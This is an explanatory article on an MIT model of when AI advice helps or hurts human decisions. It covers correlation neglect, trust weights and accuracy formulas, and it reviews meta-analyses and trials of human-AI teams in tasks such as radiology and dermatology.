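# The MIT model of when AI assistance helps or hurts human decisions

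## What did the MIT researchers announce?

The MIT model of AI-assisted decisions is a set of equations describing how a person with some evidence of her own chooses an answer after seeing an AI's advice. Its inputs are how capable the AI is, how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, and how she weighs that evidence against her own. Its outputs are the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice. Researchers call a person who sees an AI's advice and then makes the final decision a human–AI team, or just a team. Experiments on such teams have given mixed results. On average, teams performed worse than the better of their two members alone, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, though a reanalysis led by the institute's researchers suggests that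 this finding was too pessimistic.

The researchers claim that AI advice based on evidence a person has already seen can make her less accurate than she would have been without it, even when the advice is informative in itself. For example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and suspects a fracture. An AI that analyses the same image also reports a fracture, and she takes this as a second opinion and becomes surer of her diagnosis. But the AI's report rests on the same shadow she saw, so their agreement gives her almost no new information, and if the shadow is misleading, both are wrong for the same reason.

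### The announcement and the two papers

Zewe (2026) announced the work for MIT's news office on 30 November 2026 in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. The paper has six authors, with Dingwen Kong as lead author. Kong and Liang Lyu are graduate students in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, which Asu Ozdaglar heads. Saurabh Amin is a professor of civil and environmental engineering at MIT, and Dan Huttenlocher is dean of the university's college of computing. Amine Bennouna, formerly a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, is now an assistant professor at Northwestern University.

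Zewe writes that the research "will be presented" at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which implies that the organisers have accepted it. As of 5 December 2026, the authors have not yet presented it. NeurIPS (2026) is holding the conference in Sydney, with official satellites in Atlanta and Paris. It opens on 6 December, and the main sessions are scheduled for 8–10 December in Sydney and 9–11 December at the satellites.

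The same six people wrote two papers in 2026, and the announcement concerns the second, posted on 5 November. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study decisions with two possible answers, such as fracture or no fracture, and measure success by how often the answer is right. They also fit their equations to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help.

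The first paper dates from 17 February. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) derive most of their results for a person who estimates a number. They measure failure by the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, so an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1. The paper is purely theoretical. Zewe's article mentions both radiologists and estate agents who use AI to value houses. The estate agent example fits the February paper, because the agent has to name a price.

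Both papers assume a pool of cues, which are single pieces of evidence about the right answer. The person and the AI each hold some of these cues, and some are held by both. The main difference between the papers is how they model the person. In the February paper, her only fault is that she completely ignores the overlap between her cues and the AI's. In the November paper, she may allow for part of the overlap, and she may also trust the AI too much or too little. Amin and colleagues ended the February paper with a list of work still to do, which included other human biases, people who learn over time how their evidence relates to the AI's, and measurements of overlap in real data. The November paper addresses the biases and the measurements but not the learning. Its reference list does not include the February paper.

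### What "model" means here

The MIT model, like an economist's model of a shopper, is a few assumptions about what someone knows and how she reasons, from which the researchers calculate how well she will do. In most writing about AI, "model" means a trained system such as GPT-4o, but nobody trained the MIT model on anything, and it does not read X-rays or give advice. Zewe's headline could easily lead readers to expect a product, because it refers to a new model that helps people and AI work together, and the line beneath it refers to a "system".

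To use the model in a hospital, an analyst would first need records of individual cases. For each case, Kong and colleagues list the person's judgement without help, the AI's judgement, the person's judgement after seeing the AI's, and the correct answer. With enough of these records, the analyst can estimate the quantities in the model's equations and judge whether the AI's advice is worth showing. The researchers call the resulting recommendations a starting point for validation in each field, and warn that estimates from crowd workers may not carry over to medicine or hiring.

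### Odds, log-odds and Bayesian updating

In the equations, evidence has a size, measured in a unit based on odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Suppose a fracture is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a certain shadow appears three times as often in patients with a fracture as in patients without one. Seeing the shadow multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 1. Statisticians call that multiplier the likelihood ratio.

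Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, odds of 3 to 1 about 1.10, and odds of 1 to 3 about −1.10. The sign shows which answer the evidence favours, and the distance from zero shows how strongly.

Logarithms are used because they turn multiplication into addition. If the radiologist finds a second, independent sign of a fracture, as strong as the first, the log-odds go from 1.10 to 2.20, which is odds of 9 to 1 or a probability of 90%. "Independent" here means that among patients who all have a fracture, or among patients who all lack one, the presence of one sign doesn't change the probability of the other. Adding the two numbers is correct only if the signs are independent in this sense, and two readings of the same shadow are far from independent.

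Bayesian updating is the rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence. In log-odds it is a single sum:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + logarithm of the likelihood ratio

The starting probability matters a great deal, as a medical example from Amin and colleagues shows. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor correctly flags 70% of those who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not, and an AI has the same two rates. A flag is therefore 70 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. The log-odds start at −6.91, and one flag adds 4.25, bringing the total to −2.66, a probability of only 6.5%. A second, independent flag adds another 4.25, bringing the total to 1.59 and the probability to 83.1%, high enough for many doctors to begin treatment.

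If the AI's flag in the example instead just repeats the doctor's, appearing exactly when hers does, it adds no information and the right figure is still 6.5%. But a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will calculate 83.1%. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is about where the AI's answer came from.

### The two biases

Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. A person treats two sources as independent when they share evidence, and so counts the shared part twice. Bennouna compares the result to an "echo chamber" in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's release. The radiologist with the shadow on her film ends up 90% confident when 75% would be right.

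Extra confidence does not always lead to a wrong answer. When the starting odds are even and the question is whether there is a fracture, a radiologist who is 75% sure and one who is 90% sure both answer "fracture". Agreement with the AI therefore never changes the radiologist's decision, and the harm occurs when the two disagree. In the rare-disease example, agreement can change the decision because the doctor needs strong evidence before acting.

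Suppose the radiologist has also examined the patient and found the wrist neither swollen nor tender, and that this finding is four times as likely without a fracture as with one. The film favors a fracture at 3 to 1, and the examination favors no fracture at 4 to 1. Together they give odds of a fracture of 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so on her own she says "no fracture". The AI has only the film and reports a fracture. If she treats that report as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again, gets 9 to 4, or 69%, and changes her answer. She has switched from the better-supported answer to the worse one because she counted the film twice, although the AI gave her no new information.

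The second bias is the wrong level of trust. Kong and colleagues represent trust as a factor by which a person scales the AI's evidence. If the AI's report is worth 1.10 in log-odds and her factor is one half, she undertrusts the AI and treats the report as worth 0.55, or odds of about 1.7 to 1. If her factor is two, she overtrusts the AI and treats the report as worth 2.20. Unlike correlation neglect, this error does not require shared evidence. A person who undertrusts an AI will underuse good advice even if every cue behind it is new to her.

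The two errors can also partly cancel. In the wrist example, the radiologist's own log-odds are −0.29. If she gave the AI's report only a fifth of its weight, it would add 0.22, the total would stay just below zero, and she would keep her original answer. She would be right to discount the report because it is based on evidence she has already seen, but she would be doing so because she wrongly thought the AI was unreliable. This is why the release says that some undertrust can improve a team's performance.

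The researchers measure how much the biases worsen decisions by comparing the person with an ideal one, whom they call Bayes-rational. She knows exactly how much of the AI's evidence she already has, counts the shared part once, and gives the rest its full weight. Amin and colleagues point out that an informative signal can never make her decisions worse on average, because she could always ignore it. Any harm from advice in the model must therefore come from how people use it.

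### The three outcomes

For any combination of person, AI and task, the model ranks the three accuracies, and each outcome takes its name from the winner.

Complementarity means that a team of a person and an AI is more accurate than either one alone. For example, a radiologist might be right 70% of the time, an AI 75% and the two as a team 80% (these figures and the next ones are invented).

Impairment means the person alone is more accurate than either the AI alone or the two together, so the advice does harm. If the radiologist scores 70% alone, the AI 60% and the team 66%, the hospital would do better to switch the advice off.

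Automation is the case in which the AI alone is the most accurate. For example, its accuracy might be 85%, against 70% for the radiologist alone and 80% for the two together. The AI's advice raises her accuracy by ten points, but her involvement still makes the final answer less accurate than the AI's own. The term refers only to accuracy and doesn't account for who answers for a mistake, the consequences of a wrong answer, or whether patients would accept the arrangement. Amin and colleagues also use the term augmentation for any case in which the team is more accurate than the person alone. This includes all cases of complementarity and some cases of automation, such as this one.

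The outcome depends on thresholds in the AI's capability, which shift with overlap and trust. MIT's release puts this more strongly than the November paper supports. According to the copy at WebWire, a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will do worse than either member would alone, and will suffer more if the AI is more capable. In the February paper, the first claim holds for numerical estimates when overlap is high and the AI is roughly as capable as the person. It does not hold for yes-or-no decisions with even starting odds, where the team is always at least as accurate as its less accurate member under Kong and colleagues' equations. The second claim is true only for part of the range of AI capability. In the November equations, a person who ignores overlap entirely loses accuracy only when the AI is less capable than she is. As that AI improves, the loss grows, then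 shrinks, and finally becomes a gain.

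## How often do people and AI together do better than either alone?

People usually do better with an AI's advice than without it, but the average human-AI team does worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reported both findings in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. They looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the MIT model.

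The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). On average, teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the person alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the teams would average 2.3 points below the better of the two and 6.4 points above the person alone. The article *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies.

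Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" for what the MIT researchers call complementarity, when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The measured gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because tests for publication bias suggested that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. The tests showed no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better of the two alone.

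### The stronger partner and the type of task

The shortfall comes from experiments in which the AI was the stronger partner. In those, the teams did better than the people alone (g = 0.74) but considerably worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Where the person was stronger, the team on average beat both (g = 0.46). The typical disappointing result was therefore automation, not impairment, in the MIT model's terms. But results varied widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner, so they could easily include cases of impairment.

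Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the contrast while holding most other conditions equal. Several tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They gained more from the advice than the bird classifiers did, but were still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but their data cannot test it.

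The results also varied by type of task. The average against the better partner was −0.27 for decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image. This difference is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is uncertain because its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48 and it rests on only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to the routine parts of creative work, which a person can hand to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer to the same question. Only three experiments gave them separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

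The MIT model deals with the decision tasks, which made up about 85% of the comparisons and had the worse record.

### The record with generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers systems older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a version that updates itself, in which AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the figures. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports its results as of 26 October 2026 for generative AI only, from 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. The overall pattern is the same. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

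As in 2024, teams beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but this time they did not where the person was stronger. The earlier finding was that strong performers gained a good deal from weaker AI, so the case for giving experts a weaker adviser now looks less secure.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include a score for the AI alone. Most experiments on generative AI therefore cannot show whether the team beat the AI, and those that can may not be typical. The automated reading of papers is another source of error, though probably a small one. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, checked a sample of the decisions about which papers to keep. It agreed with 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It also found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work,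 so it lags behind the newest systems.

### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

In most experiments, a person works briefly with an unfamiliar AI and never finds out whether she or the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this makes teams look worse than they could be. Their paper is the reanalysis that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced in October 2026, when it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

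The team went back to the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what each had offered participants. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after a case or a batch of cases. Those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

The researchers then estimated how the teams' results varied with feedback and with explanations of the AI's answers. They used Bayesian meta-regression, averaging over many statistical models with different assumptions, including about publication bias. The estimates below compare the team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Given the models, each credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

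| Conditions in the study | Comparisons | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows are a subset of the first two. Among studies with explanations, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it made none, which is conventionally considered strong evidence. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether they should trust the AI.

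The reanalysis does not establish that human-AI teams given feedback beat their better member, because both intervals for studies with feedback include zero. The 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations come from only four papers. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have done better for another reason. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the characteristics Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the direction of the effect held in all 12 versions, but they too say that only experiments can show cause.

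The estimates may also be too low, because most studies report one average over the whole session, which mixes early cases, before anyone could have learned much, with later ones. In three datasets that recorded each case separately, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, provided they had an informative signal to learn from. This may not happen in everyday chatbot use. Stefan Herzog, one of the lead researchers, points out in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's release that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so cannot replace independent feedback.

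### When a better AI makes the team worse

What people learn about an AI can also go out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that improving an AI's accuracy with an update can make the human-AI team less accurate, because the AI starts making mistakes where its users have learned to rely on it.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays, of which 20 are blurred. The AI is right on all 80 sharp films and wrong on all the blurred ones, an accuracy of 80%. She has noticed this, so she accepts its answer on sharp films and judges the blurred ones herself, getting 14 of them right. Together they score 94%. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 85%: it now gets 15 of the blurred films right but only 70 of the sharp ones. If she keeps to her old habit, the team gets 70 sharp films and 14 blurred ones right, or 84%. The AI has gained five points and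 the team has lost ten. (The figures are invented.)

Bansal and colleagues called an update compatible if it preserves what users have learned about when to trust the AI. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates, and they proposed a method that penalises an updated AI for new errors. The X-ray example does not involve double counting of shared evidence, which is the fault at the centre of the MIT model. A hospital could therefore avoid that fault and still lose accuracy when it installs a better AI.

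### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

A large experiment on skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, shows in more detail who follows AI advice. MIT researchers ran it with colleagues elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the design and results.

In the first part, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless moles. They judged each image with and without the AI. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten of the twelve, or 83.3%. The participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI, but they would have done better still by accepting its answer every time.

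Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as a paragraph written by a language model. Among those who read the paragraph, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the figures were 8.6 and 14.6. The written explanations gave the largest overall gain, but only because the AI was usually right. If these gains and losses stayed the same, an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would have made people who read its explanations less accurate.

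In the second part, 153 primary care doctors typed in a diagnosis for images of 34 skin conditions, a much harder task. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice barely affected them, so Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians caught the AI's errors. This needs some caution because doctors who are right on about one image in nine have little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same images supports the conclusion better, since a larger share of the students were right only when the AI was right.

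The doctors' resistance also hurt their accuracy, which the headline result doesn't show. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right on about 79% of the doctors' images, so doctors who reached 33% with its help must have rejected or overlooked much correct advice. This would count as undertrust in the MIT model, though the doctors had no way of knowing how good the AI was on these images, and in a clinic they would also have had the patient's history.

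### Two answers to "did AI help?"

Of these experiments, the one with doctors had the largest gain by one measure and the largest shortfall by the other. All figures in the table are differences in percentage points.

| Task | Team compared with person alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Bird images | +9 | +9 |
| Fake hotel reviews | +14 | −4 |
| Melanoma or mole, lay people | +6.1 | −7.5 |
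| Skin conditions, doctors | +21.5 | about −46 |

The right comparison depends on the decision someone has to make. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge, for legal or ethical reasons, needs to know whether the doctor does better with or without the AI. If the hospital could let the AI decide alone, it also needs to know how well the AI does by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues add that average accuracy may be the wrong measure where rare mistakes are very harmful, because a person who prevents a few of them may be worth keeping even if they lower the average.

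Many of the large trials of 2026 only compare people using AI with people working without it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools to work with or without AI. On tasks beyond their training, access to AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points, with no sign that the apprentices understood the tasks less well immediately afterwards. The trial does not show how the AI would have scored on the same tasks by itself.

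*An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which members of the public tried to identify skin conditions. Those who searched the web identified 7.9% correctly, and those who used an AI tool identified 22.8%. A third group did better still, identifying 36.2% with a similar interface that drew its answers from a panel of dermatologists.

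When researchers have also tested the AI alone, doctors using it have often done no better than the AI did. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In the second, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

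Using AI can change how well a person later performs alone. In randomised trials with 1,222 participants, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did better on arithmetic and reading tasks while they had an AI. When it was taken away after about ten minutes, these participants did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. An employer who compares staff with and without a tool they use every day could therefore overstate what the tool adds, because some of the gap may be a loss of unaided skill or effort.

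The 2024 meta-analysis tested many possible reasons why some teams succeed and others fail, including the type of AI, the participants' background and whether the AI stated its confidence. It did not test how much of the AI's evidence the person already had. Two experiments with equally capable people and equally capable AIs would therefore look the same in its data, even if one AI read the same X-ray as the doctor and the other read a blood test the doctor had never seen.

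## How does the model describe what the person and the AI know?

In the MIT model, a person and an AI each hold some cues from a common pool. The model's main quantities come from counting these cues. Capability increases with the number of cues held, and overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person also holds. Two other numbers describe how the person combines the AI's evidence with her own.

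Each step below uses the same example, with invented numbers. A radiologist has 10 cues about whether a patient's wrist is fractured. An AI has 5 cues, 4 of which she also has. Together they have 11 different cues: 6 that only she has, 4 that they share and 1 that only the AI has. The accuracies come from the formulas in Kong and colleagues' November paper, not from measurements of real people.

### Cues

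The right answer is either yes or no, and the two are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. A cue works like a measurement that tends to be higher when the answer is yes. Its values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) both among patients with a fracture and among those without one. The two curves have the same width, but the average is higher for patients with a fracture.

A value halfway between the two averages favours neither answer. Values above the halfway point favour yes and values below it favour no, and the log-odds they contribute grow in proportion to their distance from that point. A single number, θ, measures how informative the cue is:

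θ = (difference between the two averages)² / (2 × variance of the measurement)

θ is also the average log-odds that the cue contributes towards the right answer. In the example every cue has a θ of 0.1, which means that the two averages are only 0.45 standard deviations apart. This is weak evidence, and a single cue of this kind points to the wrong answer about 41% of the time.

Cues can include background knowledge as well as observations. In Amin and colleagues' medical example, a doctor's information includes her training and her observation that a patient looks tired, while the AI's includes textbooks and earlier patients' records.

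Among patients with the same true answer, the cues are independent of each other, so their log-odds can be added. The person's cues add up to ℓ_H and the AI's to ℓ_A. Each total contains everything those cues reveal about the answer.

### Capability and accuracy

Capability, written τ, is the sum of θ over all the cues a person or AI holds. The radiologist's capability is τ_H = 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the AI's is τ_A = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

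Someone with capability τ has a total that averages τ in the direction of the right answer, with a variance of 2τ. She answers yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below. For patients with a fracture, the radiologist's total averages 1, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. She gets the answer wrong when the total falls below zero, which is 0.71 standard deviations below its average. About 24% of a bell curve lies below that point, so she is right 76.0% of the time. The general formula is:

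accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ/2))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84.1%. The AI's accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%.

| Number of cues (θ = 0.1 each) | Capability | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 69.1% |
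| 10 | 1 | 76.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 84.1% |
| 40 | 4 | 92.1% |

Each additional cue raises accuracy by less than the one before. The first 20 cues raise it from 50% to 84.1%, and the next 20 raise it to 92.1%.

Amin and colleagues use the same pool of cues for numerical estimates. Each cue is a noisy reading of the number being estimated, such as the price of a house. Capability is the precision of the average reading, which is one divided by the variance of that average. Averaging twice as many readings doubles the precision.

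### Overlap

Overlap is the number of shared cues divided by the number of cues the AI holds:

λ = shared cues / AI's cues = 4/5 = 0.8

Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. The radiologist has 4 of the AI's 5 cues, so the overlap is 0.8, even though the AI has only 4 of her 10. If a person with the AI's 5 cues took advice from an AI with the radiologist's 10, the same 4 shared cues would give an overlap of only 0.4.

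The AI cannot have more cues in common with the person than the person holds, so a high overlap limits how capable the AI can be. Its capability is at most τ_H/λ, which is 1.25 in the example. An AI at that limit would have all 10 of the radiologist's cues and two or three others.

Kong and colleagues' Lemma 2.1 puts capability and overlap together. For a given right answer, ℓ_H and ℓ_A are jointly normal, with these properties:

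| | Person's total, ℓ_H | AI's total, ℓ_A |
|---|---|---|
| Average if the answer is yes | τ_H | τ_A |
| Average if the answer is no | −τ_H | −τ_A |
| Variance | 2τ_H | 2τ_A |

Each total leans towards the right answer by an amount equal to its holder's capability. The covariance of the two totals, which measures how far they vary together, is 2λτ_A. Shared cues make the totals err in the same direction more often than they would by chance. In the example, each of the four shared cues adds 0.2, so the covariance is 0.8.

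Dividing the covariance by the variance of the AI's total gives λ again, so λ is the slope of the regression line that predicts the person's total from the AI's. Among patients with a fracture, when the AI's total is higher by 1, the radiologist's is higher by 0.8 on average. An analyst can therefore estimate overlap from records of what the person and the AI concluded, without identifying any cues.

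Kong and colleagues offer the pool of cues as a source of intuition. Language models do not literally draw cues from a pool, but the accuracy formulas require only the joint distribution in the lemma. That distribution is a good approximation when many small, independent pieces of evidence add up, and a poorer one when there are few pieces or some are occasionally extreme. An estimate of overlap based on this distribution counts anything that makes the person and the AI err together. A badly worded question that misleads both would raise the estimate, even if they had learned about the subject from entirely different sources.

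Cues can also differ in how informative they are, in which case overlap is the share of the AI's capability that comes from shared cues. Suppose the AI's one new cue were worth 0.3 and its four shared cues 0.05 each. Its capability would still be 0.5 and four of its five cues would still be shared, but the overlap would be 0.4 instead of 0.8.

### How the person combines the evidence

The person sees the AI's total and adds it to her own, giving each a weight. She answers yes if the result is above zero:

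combined log-odds = w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

The weights depend on how much overlap she thinks there is. The model assumes that she knows how capable she and the AI are, but she may underestimate the overlap. She believes the overlap is αλ, where α is her correlation awareness. If α is 1, she correctly believes she has four of the AI's five cues. If α is 0.5, she believes she has two of them, and if α is 0, she believes she has none. Kong and colleagues restrict α to values between 0 and 1, so the model does not cover someone who overestimates the overlap.

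She then applies Bayesian updating correctly to this possibly mistaken belief, and finally multiplies the AI's contribution by her trust, β. Lemma 2.4 gives the resulting weights:

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

For a person who ignores the overlap completely, α is 0 and the formulas reduce to w_H = 1 and w_A = β. She gives an AI that repeats her evidence the same weight as one that brings entirely new evidence.

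The Bayes-rational person has α = 1 and β = 1. In the example, she gives her own total a weight of 0.6/0.68, or 0.88, and the AI's a weight of 0.2/0.68, or 0.29. She discounts her own evidence, even though nothing is wrong with it, because the shared cues are in both totals, so each of them receives both weights, 1.18 altogether.

Ideally, she would give each of the 11 cues a weight of 1 and be right 77.1% of the time. She cannot do this in the model because she receives the AI's evidence as a single number, and she knows how much of it she already has but not which part. The best she can do puts slightly too much weight on the shared cues and too little on the AI's new one. The AI's report raises her capability from 1 to only 1.03, whereas the new cue alone would have raised it to 1.10. Amin and colleagues' formula for numerical estimates gives the same increase.

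To find the accuracy of a person with any other weights, Kong and colleagues again divide the average of the combined log-odds by its standard deviation. Their Lemma 3.1 gives:

team accuracy = Φ(r), where r = (w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A) / √(2(w_H²τ_H + w_A²τ_A + 2w_Hw_Aλτ_A))

The table applies this formula to the ten-cue example.

| Radiologist | α | β | Weight on each of her 6 unshared cues | Weight on each of the 4 shared cues | Weight on the AI's new cue | Accuracy |
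|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 76.0% |
| Bayes-rational | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 76.3% |
| Half aware of the overlap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.52 | 0.65 | 76.1% |
| Full neglect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75.8% |
| Full neglect with undertrust | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 76.3% |
| Full neglect with overtrust | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 74.5% |

The radiologist with full neglect and β = 1 counts each shared cue twice. She makes about 24 more mistakes per 10,000 decisions with the AI than without it, while the Bayes-rational radiologist makes about 32 fewer. These differences are very small, partly because the AI adds only one weak cue to the ten the radiologist already has. The example shows how the weights work, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm advice does in practice.

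Suppose the radiologist's total for one patient is −0.3 and the AI's is 0.5. Alone, she puts the probability of a fracture at 43% and answers no. With full neglect and a trust of 1, she would add the two totals, get 0.2, and answer yes. A Bayes-rational radiologist would get −0.12, or 47%, so the AI would raise her estimate but she would still answer no.

A radiologist who neglects the overlap and gives the AI only a third of the trust it deserves is as accurate as the Bayes-rational one. With even starting odds, the yes-or-no answer depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and both radiologists weight their own total three times as heavily as the AI's. They give the same answer for every patient, although their confidence differs slightly. An observer who saw only their answers with this one AI couldn't tell that one understood the overlap and the other had made two errors that cancelled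 out.

### Why trust is not a belief about the AI's skill

The model assumes that the AI reports its log-odds, or equivalently a probability, and that these reports are calibrated. For example, the answer is yes in 70% of the cases where the AI reports a 70% probability. Because the AI's message already includes the strength of its evidence, Kong and colleagues argue in an appendix against modeling trust as an opinion about the AI's capability, τ_A, which a distrustful person would underestimate.

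The same is true of a calibrated weather forecaster. If she gives a 70% chance of rain, a listener does not need to know how skilled she is. A less skilled but equally calibrated forecaster would make confident forecasts less often, but it would still rain on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance.

The appendix proves this for a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. Suppose she believes that the AI's capability is t. She then expects its reports to average t when the answer is yes and −t when it is no, with a variance of 2t. When she receives a report of ℓ_A, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio is:

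[(ℓ_A + t)² − (ℓ_A − t)²] / 4t = 4tℓ_A / 4t = ℓ_A

Her belief about the AI's capability cancels out, so a report of 0.5 adds 0.5 to her log-odds however capable she thinks the AI is. If trust were a belief about capability, it would therefore not affect her decisions.

Kong and colleagues instead apply β as a discount after the updating. Someone with a β below 1 behaves as though the AI's reports are too extreme, and someone with a β above 1 as though they are too cautious. Since the AI in the model is calibrated, anyone with a β other than 1 misreads its reports, even when the mistake offsets correlation neglect. Real AI systems can be overconfident, in which case some discount would be correct. Many also answer in words without giving a probability.

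Zewe says people place the wrong level of trust in the AI because they are not fully aware of its "true capabilities", an interpretation that the appendix rejects. But the appendix's proof applies only to people who neglect overlap completely. For anyone who allows for some overlap, both weights depend on τ_A, so a mistaken belief about the AI's capability would change her decisions. If the radiologist in the example understood the overlap perfectly but thought the AI was as capable as she is, she would give the two totals equal weight under the formulas, and her accuracy would be 75.8%, the same as with full neglect. The model assumes that she knows both capabilities, so it cannot represent a person who overestimates a mediocre AI.

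### Does overlap change as the AI improves?

Kong and colleagues' Proposition 2.2 gives conditions under which an AI can become more capable without changing its expected overlap with a person. The person's cues are fixed, and the AI draws its cues at random from the whole pool, with equal probability. On average, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has therefore equals the share of the whole pool that the person has.

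Suppose the pool contains N cues, of which the person holds n_H and the AI holds n_A. Each of the person's cues has probability n_A/N of also being held by the AI, so they are expected to share n_H × n_A/N cues. Dividing by n_A gives an expected overlap of n_H/N, which does not depend on how many cues the AI holds.

The radiologist would expect an overlap of 0.8 under these conditions only if her 10 cues made up 80% of the pool. The pool would then contain only 12 or 13 cues, and even someone who had all of them would be right only about 79% of the time. High overlap in this version of the model therefore means the person already knows most of what anyone could know about the question.

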